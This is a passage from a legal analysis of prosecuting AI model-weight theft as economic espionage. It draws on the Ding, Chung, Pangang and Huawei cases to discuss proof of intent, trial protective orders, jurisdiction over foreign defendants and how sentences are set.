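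Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the government "could have cured it with a few sentences" by arguing that Ding intended to benefit China when he downloaded the files. The fix would have taken a little more than that, because the indictment's dates were also a problem. Prosecutors would have been safer relying on possession than on the download, because possession does not require a new taking, and Chhabria had doubted that moving the same files to another device was a new theft.

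This was easier for Chung's prosecutors because he had waived a jury. Judge Carney could decide which conduct fell within the period and put his findings in writing. Jurors who return a general guilty verdict do not specify which act they based it on, so a prosecutor in a case like Ding's should ask for a verdict form that separates copying from possession and gives the dates of each.

A possession charge would have closed the timing gap, but it might not have saved the convictions. Chhabria's remark about making money off the government concerned September to December 2023, the months such a charge would have covered. In his view, Ding still lacked the necessary intent at the end of that year. Prosecutors would have needed to persuade him, or an appeals court, that selling to a government can also mean benefiting it.

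### Profit and benefit

Someone who acts for money can still be guilty of economic espionage. Liew was paid millions of dollars, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he acted out of loyalty to China. The Act covers a person who knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government. Someone who sells stolen weights to a ministry is therefore guilty even if they care only about the price, because they know the ministry is getting a working model.

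Prosecutors need to connect the foreign government's benefit with the stolen secret. If a founder receives a state grant, spends it on office rent and never uses the stolen files, the government gains nothing from the theft. If the founder uses the files to build a computing system for a state university, the university benefits from the stolen work even though it pays full price. A university can therefore be the beneficiary. In 2020 a federal judge in San Jose convicted Hao Zhang, an engineer who had worked with the state-run Tianjin University on a business making wireless filters from American companies' designs.

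This makes Chhabria's two rulings on Ding hard to reconcile. In 2025, he accepted that intending to provide services directly to government entities would satisfy the charge. In 2026, he described similar dealings as an attempt to make money off the government. One explanation is that he had to accept the indictment's allegations in 2025, but by 2026 had seen how little had come of Ding's plans. Another is that prosecutors had not proved that the services Ding offered would use Google's secrets. Still, the slides promised to replicate Google's platform and named state customers for it. A jury considering the right months could reasonably have thought that those customers would benefit.

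The parties may also dispute the buyer's legal status. When the Senate passed the Act in 1996, the bill's managers explained that majority state ownership would not settle whether a company was a foreign instrumentality, and that a small state holding would not rule it out. They wanted courts to ask whether the government directed the company's activities in practice. Sidley notes that the definition is still broader than the one for sovereign immunity, which requires direct majority state ownership. A private AI lab with a few state investors would not automatically qualify, so prosecutors would need evidence that officials directed it, or that the engineer knew the lab would pass the model to the government.

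### A theft that takes an afternoon

An engineer can copy a model's weights in a few hours and look for a buyer months later. Suppose an engineer copies the weights on 3 March, hoping to impress a private lab in Shanghai, but the lab turns the engineer down. On 10 June the engineer offers the model to a state research institute, and sends the institute the file on 1 July. A week later, agents search the engineer's house and find another copy.

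The copying on 3 March is theft of trade secrets, but charging it as economic espionage would have the same flaw as in Ding's case. From 10 June until the search, the engineer possesses the file while intending to benefit a state institute, so prosecutors could charge economic espionage by possession for that period. The best charge would be for sending the file on 1 July, because the act and the intended beneficiary appear in the same message. Each charge should have its own dates and be explained separately in the closing argument.

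If agents arrived on 1 June, they would probably have only a theft case. Waiting for the engineer to approach a government would produce better evidence but risk losing the weights for good. A company or the FBI should nearly always stop the transfer and accept the lesser charge. Prosecutors might still find evidence from before the copying that names a state buyer, such as a request for that model, a draft offer or a talent application like Wang's.

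The engineer's other contacts would also have to relate to the model. If prosecutors charge Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer in the recorder case, with economic espionage, his alleged messages with a Saudi royal about a job would show that someone wanted to hire him, but prosecutors would still need to show that he meant the recordings, or the files he allegedly uploaded, to benefit the Saudi state. The flight that an official allegedly paid for would help prove a relationship, but not what Alfozan planned to hand over.

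If an engineer carries a training recipe in memory, the charge would be for disclosing it to someone. Intent may then be easier to prove than it was in Ding's case, because the person who receives the recipe is usually the beneficiary or someone acting for it.

### Ancestry and ties to China

Chung, Ding and all the individuals in the table of earlier cases are of Chinese descent. Critics say prosecutors and jurors too readily treat ancestry, family visits or professional contacts in China as proof of loyalty to its government. BC Law Magazine's *The China Syndrome* (2017) describes a small group of defence lawyers with a growing number of Chinese American clients facing economic espionage, trade secret and other federal charges. One of the lawyers, Peter Zeidenberg, represented Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist whose case prosecutors dropped shortly before trial in 2015.

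The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to prioritize Chinese economic espionage and related crimes. Many of its cases against academics alleged no theft. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, of defrauding NASA by hiding his ties to a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him in 2021 after the jury deadlocked. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department argued that such concealment was part of a systematic effort by China to exploit American research, while critics said it was prosecuting people for minor administrative mistakes at worst. Hu's case supports the criticism, but it did not test the intent element in section 1831 because he was not charged under the EEA.

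The best-known study of who the defendants were is *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim. He examined a sample of EEA cases from 1997 to 2015 and used defendants' names to estimate their ancestry. The share with Chinese names rose from 17 per cent before 2009 to 52 per cent afterwards. About one in five defendants with Asian names were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names.

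The rise in the Chinese share does not by itself show bias, because China's government has paid for stolen technology and may have been doing so more often. The difference in outcomes is more worrying, because we would expect cases to fail at similar rates if prosecutors had applied the same standard to everyone. But the sample was small, and a dropped charge does not prove that the defendant was innocent.

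The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said he had not found that prejudice drove the department's decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. *Ranking Member Khanna's Opening Statement*, given at a later House hearing on Chinese economic espionage, calls the Initiative "awful" and places it in a history of discrimination that includes the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882. It also refers to the real threats the United States faces.

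Chhabria raised this criticism before Ding's trial. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360. But judges can rarely review charging decisions, and he let the espionage counts go to trial. Boome told the jury that Ding could legally have left Google and founded a company in China, but could not steal Google's technology and offer to help a foreign government build it. That is a good answer on the theft counts, but on the espionage counts it depends on a link between the theft and the government that Chhabria later found missing.

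Ding's lawyers also said that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors of Chinese descent because of their race, a practice the Supreme Court banned in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). Once the defence points to signs of discrimination, prosecutors must give a neutral reason for removing the juror, and the judge then decides whether that reason is genuine. On 12 June 2026, Chhabria found the government's reasons credible and refused a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). His finding deserves some weight because he had voiced his own suspicions about the case.

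Judges can guard against the problem by asking what each piece of evidence would prove about a defendant with no family connection to the country. If an engineer from Ohio had done what Chung did, the answers to the Nanchang factory would be just as incriminating, and the dinners with consuls would be just as weak as evidence. By this test, Ding's negotiations with Lingang Group are incriminating, but a message from one of his employees is not. The employee compared their hardships with those of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left America for China in the 1950s, and Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here." Ding did not make the comparison, and his reply is no evidence that he meant to help a government.

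## Running the trial and reaching defendants abroad

Even with good evidence of the secret, the copying and the intent, prosecutors have to present their case in a public courtroom, where the defendant has the right to challenge it. A carelessly run trial could disclose parts of the secret that the thief had not already revealed.

### Protective orders and what the defence may see

Section 1835 of the EEA requires the court to make whatever orders are "necessary and appropriate" to keep trade secrets confidential. Judges usually issue a protective order, which sets out who may see the material, where, and what they must do with it afterwards. If a judge orders the disclosure of a secret, prosecutors can appeal without waiting for the trial to end. Since 2016 the judge has also had to let the owner explain under seal why the information should stay confidential. A secret does not lose its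 legal protection when the owner gives it to prosecutors or the court.

Orders under section 1835 must be consistent with the ordinary rules of procedure and evidence, so the section doesn't reduce the defendant's rights. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets the defence inspect and copy documents, data and objects that the government holds if they matter to the defence, if prosecutors plan to use them at trial, or if they came from the defendant. The judge can restrict this access for good cause. In cases involving classified information, a separate statute lets the judge replace a document with a summary. Commercial weights are not normally classified, and section 1835 has no such procedure.

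How much the defence needs to see depends on the charge. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the FBI showed the defendants documents during a sting about how to make the cancer drug Taxol. Prosecutors later blacked out parts of the documents, and the defendants wanted to read them. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the defendants did not need the blacked-out text to dispute whether the information was really secret, because they were charged with attempt and conspiracy, which do not require a real secret. A defendant charged with a completed theft has a much stronger claim to see the material, because nobody can argue that information was public without knowing what it is. If the weights are too sensitive to bring into the case, prosecutors could choose to charge only attempt or conspiracy.

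### Who inspects the weights, and where

The FBI would probably hold the engineer's drive, so Rule 16 would apply to the copy on it. The government does not possess the lab's original, so the defence would need a subpoena to get it.

The court can use a file's hash in place of the weights to decide whether the file on the drive is the lab's. If the defence agrees that it is, both sides can sign a statement saying so, and nobody has to open the file. If the defence disagrees, its expert should be able to compute the hashes independently. But a hash is not evidence that the weights were secret or valuable. The defence might want to compare the model's performance with that of free models, or measure how far it differs from a published model that the lab started from. A written description would not be enough for either test.

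Civil courts already have a workable way to protect source code. The model protective order used by the federal court in San Francisco requires the code to be kept on a secured computer in a locked room, with no internet connection, and forbids the other side to copy it onto any storage device. Weights would need the same kind of room and a server full of AI chips. The lab has suitable servers, but its staff might see which tests the defence was running and tell the prosecutors. A disconnected server at an FBI office or a neutral site would be fairer, provided that the activity logs went to someone outside the prosecution team. Congress has required something similar for images of child abuse, which defence experts must examine at a government facility. It has passed no such law for weights, so a judge would have to find good cause under Rule 16 to impose these restrictions.

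Choosing an expert to examine a frontier model may be harder than choosing the room for the examination, because many qualified people work for or advise the lab's competitors. The defendant will usually need access too, at least with a lawyer present, and there is less reason to object because the defendant has seen the material before.

Weights are easier to protect at trial than a training recipe, because jurors don't need to look at a trillion numbers and spectators could learn nothing from a few of them. If the secret is a single training setting, though, jurors have to know the setting to decide whether anybody had published it. The judge can put it in a sealed exhibit and have witnesses call it "setting four". Closing the courtroom is a last resort. Under *Waller v. Georgia* (1984), the judge must identify an overriding interest, close no more of the hearing than necessary, consider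 alternatives and give reasons. Judge Graber handled a similar problem in her published opinion in Chung's appeal, which relies heavily on the number of elements in Boeing's antenna without stating that number.

### Why a company might not report a theft

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee forum. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is usually better placed than a company to find out whether a hacker has such ties.

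A company that reports a theft gives prosecutors control of the case. They decide whom to charge and whether to accept a plea, and their interests may differ from the company's. The company's engineers have to spend weeks explaining their work to agents and then to a jury. Defence lawyers will look for weaknesses in the company's security, as Ding's did with the number of people who could open Google's files, and customers and investors may hear about them. The defence can also exploit the company's fear of disclosure by demanding so much sensitive material that the company starts to want the case dropped.

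If a lab delays reporting a suspected theft to law enforcement while its lawyers consider the publicity, the weights may be abroad by the time they decide. The lab can suspend an employee in the meantime, but it cannot get a warrant to search the employee's house or personal account.

### Boeing's reviews of the papers

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence any favourable evidence they hold. To get a new trial, a defendant has to show that the evidence was favourable, that the government suppressed it, and that there is a reasonable probability it would have changed the result. Chung's appeal involved three documents of this kind.

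Two were Boeing's own reviews. The engineers Tony Chi and William Novak, Chung's former supervisor, had written a summary of the content and sensitivity of the papers from Chung's house. Boeing handed it over shortly before the trial in response to a subpoena, but Chung's lawyers did not notice it among the other material until 8 June 2009, the day before the trial's fifth day. They called Novak back to question him about it. The judge then ordered Boeing to look for similar reports, and on 15 June it produced a spreadsheet in which Novak had reviewed a series of trial exhibits. Novak testified again, as did the lead FBI agent.

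Graber rejected the complaint about both documents because the defence had used them at trial. Chung's lawyer had also told the judge that his client was "not ultimately prejudiced". Graber does not describe what the reviews concluded. Presumably they rated some papers as less sensitive than prosecutors would have liked, since the defence was keen to use them.

After a theft of weights, the lab's staff would write the same sort of review, probably in a hurry. Someone might call the stolen file "an old checkpoint, low risk" on the first day and the company's most valuable asset a month later, and both descriptions could be honest. The defence would want the first description, and prosecutors who had it would have to hand it over. If only the lab had it, the defence could try a subpoena, as Chung's lawyers did with Boeing. A review that the lab's lawyers commissioned may be privileged, but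 the lab can lose that protection by sharing the review with the government. The sensible course is to keep every version, have the writers state only what they know, and assume that someone will read it aloud in court. Boeing was lucky that its summary emerged before the verdict, when Novak could still be asked about it at trial, and a lab should not count on the same luck.

### The professor the FBI had interviewed

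The defence did not receive the third document before the verdict. It was an FBI memorandum of a telephone interview with Professor Gu of the Harbin Institute of Technology, to whom Chung had written in 1979 about contributing to China's "Four Modernizations". The opinion does not indicate that he was related to Gu Weihao, the aviation official in the case. The professor told the agent that he did not know Chung and had not received anything from him. When the agent read him his own thank-you letter, he said that he must have received the materials after all but still did not remember Chung.

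After the trial, Chung's lawyers learned that the professor was living in the United States as a naturalized citizen. He told them the materials could have come from textbooks or other publications, and that Chinese intellectuals worldwide used the phrase about modernizations without meaning to support the regime. He said he had told the FBI essentially the same thing.

Graber held that the memorandum itself did not help Chung, since it recorded only that the professor had forgotten him. Even if it would have led the defence to the professor, his explanation covered only one letter from 1979, and prosecutors had plenty of other evidence, such as the 1985 correspondence with a Chinese aviation company. That seems right on the facts of Chung's case, but failing to disclose such a memorandum would be much more dangerous in a case like Ding's, where the evidence about the foreign government was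 thin. A witness who could give one patriotic phrase an innocent meaning might well have changed the result there.

The same applies to interviews a lab conducts for its damage assessment. If a colleague tells the lab's investigator that engineers often copied weights to that server, and the investigator's notes go to the FBI, prosecutors cannot withhold the notes from the defense just because the colleague seems confused.

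### A certificate and a shopping list

The State Department certificate that Chung's documents contained export-controlled data also raised a Sixth Amendment problem. Defendants have the right to confront the witnesses against them, and they cannot cross-examine a certificate. The Supreme Court had applied that right to forensic laboratory certificates in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, decided in June 2009 while Chung's case was still before Carney. That ruling probably explains why the government conceded that admitting the State Department certificate was an error.

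Graber found the error harmless partly because Carney's decision did not mention the export status of the charged papers, and partly because the defence could question live witnesses about whether the information was public. The first reason would not be available after an ordinary jury trial, because jurors do not explain their verdicts. A prosecutor who showed a jury an official certificate that some weights were "controlled technology" would find it harder to prove that the certificate did not affect the verdict.

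A damage assessment written for the prosecution has the same weakness, because its author has to testify. Prosecutors cannot safely send another expert to repeat an absent colleague's findings, since the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that the defendant's right to confront witnesses extends to the absent analyst's statements if the expert's opinion depends on their truth. Certificates that only authenticate a log or a copy of a drive do not raise this problem, because they do not interpret what the records show.

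The unaddressed list found in Chi Mak's home caused less trouble. It was a request for Boeing's technical information on chemical milling, a NASA program for structural analysis, and manufacturing standards for the F-15 and F-18 fighters. It was in an envelope addressed to Mak, with his sister's return address. Chung's lawyers objected that the list was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Graber held that the list asserted nothing, because a request for information cannot be true or false.

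On appeal, Chung's lawyers also argued that nothing connected the list to him. They had not raised this at trial, so Graber looked only for an obvious error. She found none, because Gu Weihao had named Mak as the channel to Chung, Chung had access to the information, and agents had found matching papers in his house. She also thought the list had probably not affected the verdict, since prosecutors had two other lists.

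A message asking an AI engineer for "the data mix and the failed runs" would be admissible on the same reasoning. To help assess the damage, the lab's staff could compare the request with the files the engineer copied. Prosecutors could not put the damage assessment before the jury as easily as the request, because the assessment is full of assertions.

### Crimes committed abroad

Section 1837 extends the EEA to conduct outside the United States if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under American law. It also extends the Act to conduct abroad by anyone else, including a foreign company, if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

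If an engineer copied weights in San Francisco as part of a conspiracy with a company in Shanghai, the copying would satisfy that requirement. The link is weaker if the company knew nothing about the theft and bought the file a year later from a broker in Singapore. Prosecutors would then look for an act in the US that furthered the company's own crime, such as a payment through a US bank or a download from a US server. Sales might be enough. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a civil case to which the same section applied, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that a Chinese radio maker had furthered its misappropriation by promoting the resulting products at American trade shows. Offering a stolen model to American customers seems similar.

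### Xu Yanjun's trip to Belgium

Jurisdiction is of little use if prosecutors cannot bring the defendant to court. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so people it charges there are safe from US arrest until they leave the country.

Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, travelled to Belgium to meet an engineer who worked at GE Aviation in Ohio, and Belgian police arrested him in April 2018. Xu had arranged for the engineer to give a talk in Nanjing in 2017, and afterwards asked him for technical information about the company's composite fan blades. By then the FBI had found out, and the engineer carried on the correspondence under its direction, with GE's help. When Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, the engineer sent one that GE had approved. Belgium extradited Xu in October 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice,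 he was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

The jury convicted him of attempt and conspiracy, so prosecutors did not need to show that he had received a genuine secret. The same operation could work with model weights, since a lab could prepare a convincing decoy. But it depends on the lab noticing the approach early, an employee willing to help, and a buyer who insists on meeting in person. A buyer of weights might settle for an upload.

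The United States released Xu in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange with China. Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, had returned home in a similar way. Canada arrested her in 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank. She returned to China in 2021 as China freed two Canadians, and the United States dropped its case. When a foreign government cares enough about a defendant, the final outcome may depend on negotiations between governments rather than on prosecutors.

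### Fourteen years of United States v. Pangang

A foreign company cannot be arrested while traveling, as a person can, and the longest attempt to try a company for economic espionage ended without a verdict. In 2012 prosecutors added the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, and three subsidiaries to the case against Walter Liew over DuPont's titanium dioxide process. They accused the companies of conspiring with him and, according to *United States v. Pangang Group* (Collins, 2021), of arranging for unknown hackers to break into DuPont's computers.

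The companies' American lawyers first argued in court that nobody had properly served their clients with a summons. Rule 4 of the criminal rules then required prosecutors to deliver the summons to a company's officer or agent and mail a copy to an address in the United States. Pangang had no such address. Prosecutors tried an American affiliate, but Judge Jeffrey White ruled that they had served the wrong defendants and had not met the mailing requirement, Courthouse News reported.

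The government asked for a change in the rule, and the new version took effect on 1 December 2016. The committee that drafted it explained in its notes, included in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, that the mailing requirement "should not shield a defendant organization" that already has notice of the case. The new version lets prosecutors serve a company abroad by any means that gives it notice. Prosecutors delivered the summonses to the companies' lawyers, White accepted that, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit declined to interfere. The companies pleaded not guilty that September, six years after they were charged.

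Next the companies claimed sovereign immunity, which protects a state from being tried in another state's courts. They argued that because the indictment called them foreign instrumentalities, they must also be instrumentalities under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. Judge Daniel Collins, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected this in July 2021 because the Act defines the term more narrowly and the companies had offered no evidence that China directly held a majority of their shares.

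In 2023 the Supreme Court decided, in a case about the Turkish bank Halkbank, that the immunity statute does not apply to criminal cases. Any immunity had to come from the common law, the older rules that judges developed, so Pangang claimed immunity again under those rules.

Collins (2025), in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*, found that the common law gives a state-owned company immunity only if it performs functions like those of a government department. An American judge had held the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company immune in 1952 because Britain had set it up to fuel its navy. Pangang, by contrast, made steel and other metals. Neither control by a Chinese state agency nor China's official wish to develop the titanium process made it immune. The companies also argued that states engage in espionage, but Collins answered that stealing a commercial rival's secrets to compete with it is not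 something only states do. He added that, if any doubt remained, courts should give weight to the executive branch's view, and the government's 13 years of prosecution showed that the executive did not regard the companies as immune.

The trial opened on 7 July 2026. The court had planned for it to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. On 13 July prosecutors asked to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which means they can never bring them again. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed the same day.

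The notice gave no reason for the dismissal, and the real reason is still unknown. Sidley emphasizes how hard it was to prove such old conduct across borders. Prosecutors had also belatedly handed over FBI interview notes that they had earlier said did not exist. David Ryan, a former prosecutor quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026), called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but warned against assuming that it caused the dismissal, since formal FBI reports usually contain the substance of such notes. In Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in Daily Journal on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal of Pangang* (2026), he observes that in old cases memories fade and often nobody has preserved the witnesses' testimony in depositions. Those problems could plausibly explain the dismissal, but prosecutors would normally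 have known about them before the trial began.

Age alone does not explain it. Sisak and Neumeister (2026) report in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* that Huawei's trial that autumn included evidence about Cisco source code found in its software more than 20 years earlier, and the jury still convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts. It acquitted Huawei of racketeering and conspiring to obstruct justice. No individual stood trial, and Huawei plans to appeal.

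### Charging a company that has the weights

A Chinese AI company that received stolen weights could no longer raise Pangang's objections to service, at least in the Ninth Circuit. Immunity would also fail for a private company and for nearly any state-owned company that sells its models. A state laboratory that built models only for the armed forces would have a better argument, since its work looks more like fuelling a navy than making steel. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* (2025) notes that the Second Circuit relied on the commercial nature of the bank's activities in its Halkbank ruling. Under that approach, the laboratory's immunity could depend on whether it used the weights to run a paid service or to analyse intelligence.

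The company might still not come to court. Huawei had good reason to appear, because American subsidiaries were among the defendants from the start of the trade secret charge, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged*. An AI company with no American staff, property or customers could ignore the summons. The amended rule says that a judge may then "take any action authorized by United States law", but that is little threat to a company with nothing in the country, and American courts do not ordinarily try defendants who have never appeared.

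If the company does appear in court, it gains a defendant's right to inspect the evidence. Inspecting the weights would do little extra harm, because the company is accused of having them already. But to prove where the suspect model came from, the lab might have to produce records of how it trained the original, and a competitor could learn more from those than from the weights. The protective order should limit such records to outside lawyers and approved experts. Prosecutors can also reduce what they have to reveal by charging only conspiracy or attempt, as they did with Pangang and Huawei.

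Prosecutors should move faster than they did against Pangang. If a weights case took 14 years, jurors would hear about a model nobody had used for a decade, from engineers who had since worked at several other companies. The engineer who took the file is usually the defendant within reach, so the engineer's trial should come first. Prosecutors could keep any charges against the company's executives sealed until one of them travels, and ask the judge for permission to record depositions from witnesses who may not be available later.

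## Measuring loss and setting the punishment

Chung and Ding both kept copies of their employers' secrets, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that either man had handed over any of the charged documents. Yet Carney sentenced Chung to 188 months in prison, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day. Much of the difference comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, which gave the two judges very different starting points.

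The guidelines give each crime an offence level and add levels for facts such as the size of the loss. A table then converts the total and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months in prison. For a first offender, level 8 means 0 to 6 months, level 14 means 15 to 21, and level 30 means 97 to 121. Since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005, the range has been advisory. A judge must still calculate it correctly, but may then impose a sentence above or below it.

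### The guideline that Carney borrowed

Economic espionage comes under the guideline for theft, which in Chung's case started at level 6 and rose with the financial loss. The foreign agent count has no guideline of its own, so Carney used the one for gathering national defence information, which sets level 30, or 35 if the information is top secret. As Graber explains, the agent, espionage and conspiracy counts formed one group, and the guideline with the highest level applies to the whole group.

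Chung's lawyers wanted Carney to use the theft guideline for the agent count as well. Carney refused because nobody could accurately measure the money lost when someone acts as a foreign agent. Graber upheld his choice.

The choice let prosecutors avoid a dispute over the size of the loss that they might not have won. The largest figure in evidence was the cost of developing the Tail Service Mast, close to $50 million. Under the theft guideline of the time, a loss just below $50 million would have added 22 levels to a base of 6, and the intent to benefit China another two, for a total of 30, the same level Carney reached by the other route. But Boeing still had its mast and its papers, so a judge could have put the loss at zero, which would have led to level 8, or 0 to 6 months.

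Chung's 188 months is well above the range for level 30. It is the top of the range for level 34 and the bottom for level 36, so Carney probably added levels for something like abuse of a position of trust. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010), Carney said at the hearing that he could not "put a price tag" on national security. He also wanted to use the sentence to tell China to "stop sending your spies here". Two years earlier he had given Chi Mak more than 24 years. Carney also gave Chung, who was 73, three years of supervised release.

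A prosecutor could try the same approach against an engineer who took model weights on a foreign official's instructions. If the judge found no financial loss, economic espionage alone would now result in an offence level of 14. A conviction for acting as a foreign agent could raise that to 30, but only if the judge agreed that the guideline for national defence information was the closest fit for a commercial model.

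### Actual and intended loss

Without an agent count, the sentence depends mostly on loss. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the judge uses the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm the crime caused that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Intended loss is the financial harm the defendant "purposely sought to inflict", even if it was unlikely or impossible. To estimate the loss from a stolen trade secret, the judge may consider what the secret cost to develop or how much the crime reduced its value.

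An owner whose file has been copied still has the file, so prosecutors often struggle to prove actual loss. Intended loss is also difficult to prove, because most people who steal a trade secret want to get rich or get a better job, and harm to the owner is a side effect. Such a side effect is enough for a conviction under section 1832, but intended loss requires that the thief's purpose was to cause the harm.

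Prosecutors and defense lawyers can therefore reach very different loss figures. Shan Shi, a businessman, was convicted of conspiring to steal foam technology. Before his sentencing, his lawyers put the loss at zero and the government put it at about $3 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*. Shi's lawyers argued that the technology's owner had lost nothing and that he had never intended it to lose anything.

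Appeals courts have overturned sentences over how the loss was calculated. Yihao Pu copied trading software from the investment firm Citadel, and the trial judge treated its development cost, about $12 million, as the intended loss. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit sent the case back because the evidence did not show that Pu had meant to cause a loss of that size. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit upheld the economic espionage convictions of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings, but threw out her 168-month sentence because of errors in calculating the intended loss. Neither ruling binds judges in California, but *Pu* suggests that a prosecutor who presents a lab's training bill as the loss may also need evidence that the thief meant to cause a loss of that size.

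### Ding's year less a day

Ding's lawyers took the same position as Shi's. According to MLex, they argued for a sentencing range of 0 to 6 months because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding intended any. They asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. Prosecutors relied on intended loss, and the defence responded by citing Chhabria's assessment of the evidence, including that Ding had seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground.

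That last argument is weaker than it looks, because intended loss includes harm that the defendant had no realistic chance of causing. The better argument is that Ding's purpose was to win customers in China, and a start-up selling computing power to Chinese universities would probably have taken few of them from Google.

The espionage acquittal also removed a four-level increase, which the theft guideline adds if the defendant knew or intended that the crime would benefit a foreign government. Since November 2024, the guidelines have generally barred judges from counting conduct of which a federal court has acquitted the defendant. Even if Chhabria could have counted it, he had already found the evidence of that intent lacking.

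On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term is about twice the maximum in the range that the defence proposed. It is consistent with a finding of a small loss, but also with a finding of a much larger loss and a decision to go far below the resulting range. Law360 reported that less than two weeks earlier Chhabria had called the theft "feeble", a view that would give him an obvious reason for leniency.

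The missing day probably has to do with immigration. Ding is a Chinese national, and federal law treats a theft offence as an aggravated felony if the sentence is at least a year, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. The shorter term may keep him in prison longer, because only federal prisoners with sentences longer than a year can earn time off for good conduct, up to 54 days per year.

Chhabria could order restitution without rejecting the argument for zero loss. Restitution can cover what a victim spends on taking part in the investigation and prosecution, such as the time of employees who testify, but the guidelines exclude the cost of helping prosecutors from loss. Counting the whole $190,000 as loss would have added ten levels under the table then in force, giving a range of 21 to 27 months before other adjustments.

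Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. One of them has probably misplaced a zero, and only checking the written judgment can confirm which. A $2,500 fine would fit an offence level of 6 to 9, and a $25,000 fine a level of 10 or more, although judges can set fines outside the recommended range.

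### One set of weights at three prices

Suppose an engineer with no criminal record copies the weights of a model that cost $78 million to train, the estimated training cost of GPT-4. A jury convicts the engineer. The defence says the lab has lost nothing, prosecutors propose using the training cost as the measure of loss, and the lab claims $1 billion in lost revenue.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November, raise the loss table's thresholds to account for inflation for the first time since 2015. The law firm Benesch notes that the changes apply only to defendants sentenced on or after that date, so they do not apply to Ding. According to JD Supra, the guideline adds two levels to the increase for loss if the defendant knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States. If the defendant knew or intended that a foreign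 government would benefit, it instead adds four levels and sets a minimum offense level of 14.

| Loss | Levels added for loss | Weights meant to stay in the US | Weights meant to go abroad | Foreign government meant to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Level 6: 0–6 months | Level 8: 0–6 months | Level 14: 15–21 months |
| $78 million | 22 | Level 28: 78–97 months | Level 30: 97–121 months | Level 32: 121–151 months |
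| $1 billion | 30 | Level 36: 188–235 months | Level 38: 235–293 months | Level 40: 292–365 months |

These figures leave out other adjustments. Abuse of a position of trust would typically add two levels, and a clean record could take two off, so those may cancel out. A guilty plea usually takes off two or three levels. The statutory maximum for each count also limits the sentence, so prosecutors would need several counts to reach the ranges in the bottom row. Under the old table, $78 million would have added 24 levels instead of 22.

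Each price has a problem. Zero is hard to accept for something so expensive, but it may be correct if agents recover the only copy before anyone runs it. Invoices can document the training cost, but the lab still has what it paid for, and the defence will cite *Pu*. Lost revenue is the most natural measure if the thief publishes the weights and customers stop paying. Otherwise the lab would have to show that particular customers left because of the stolen copy, and not because a competitor released something better.

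A training recipe may be easier to price in small pieces. In the earlier example, a competitor would have had to spend $2 million on test runs to find the ten remembered settings. If a judge accepted that amount as the loss, it would add 14 offense levels, for a sentencing range of 33 to 41 months.

The theft guideline works worst when a foreign army or intelligence service gets the model and uses it in secret. The lab might not lose any customers, so the loss could be close to zero and the range only 15 to 21 months, even though this theft would worry the government most. The judge could go above the range and cite national security, much as Carney did when he refused to put a price on the documents. The guidelines dropped formal "departures" in November 2025, so the judge would have to justify the longer sentence under the general sentencing statute.

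The value placed on the weights matters just as much when the defendant is a company that knowingly bought them for a foreign government. The guidelines start the fine at the largest of three amounts, which are the table figure for the offense level, the company's gain, and the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused. At level 14, the starting figure would be $200,000 if there were no gain or loss, but $78 million if the loss were $78 million. The judge then multiplies that figure according to how blameworthy the company was.

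### From 18 months to 20 years

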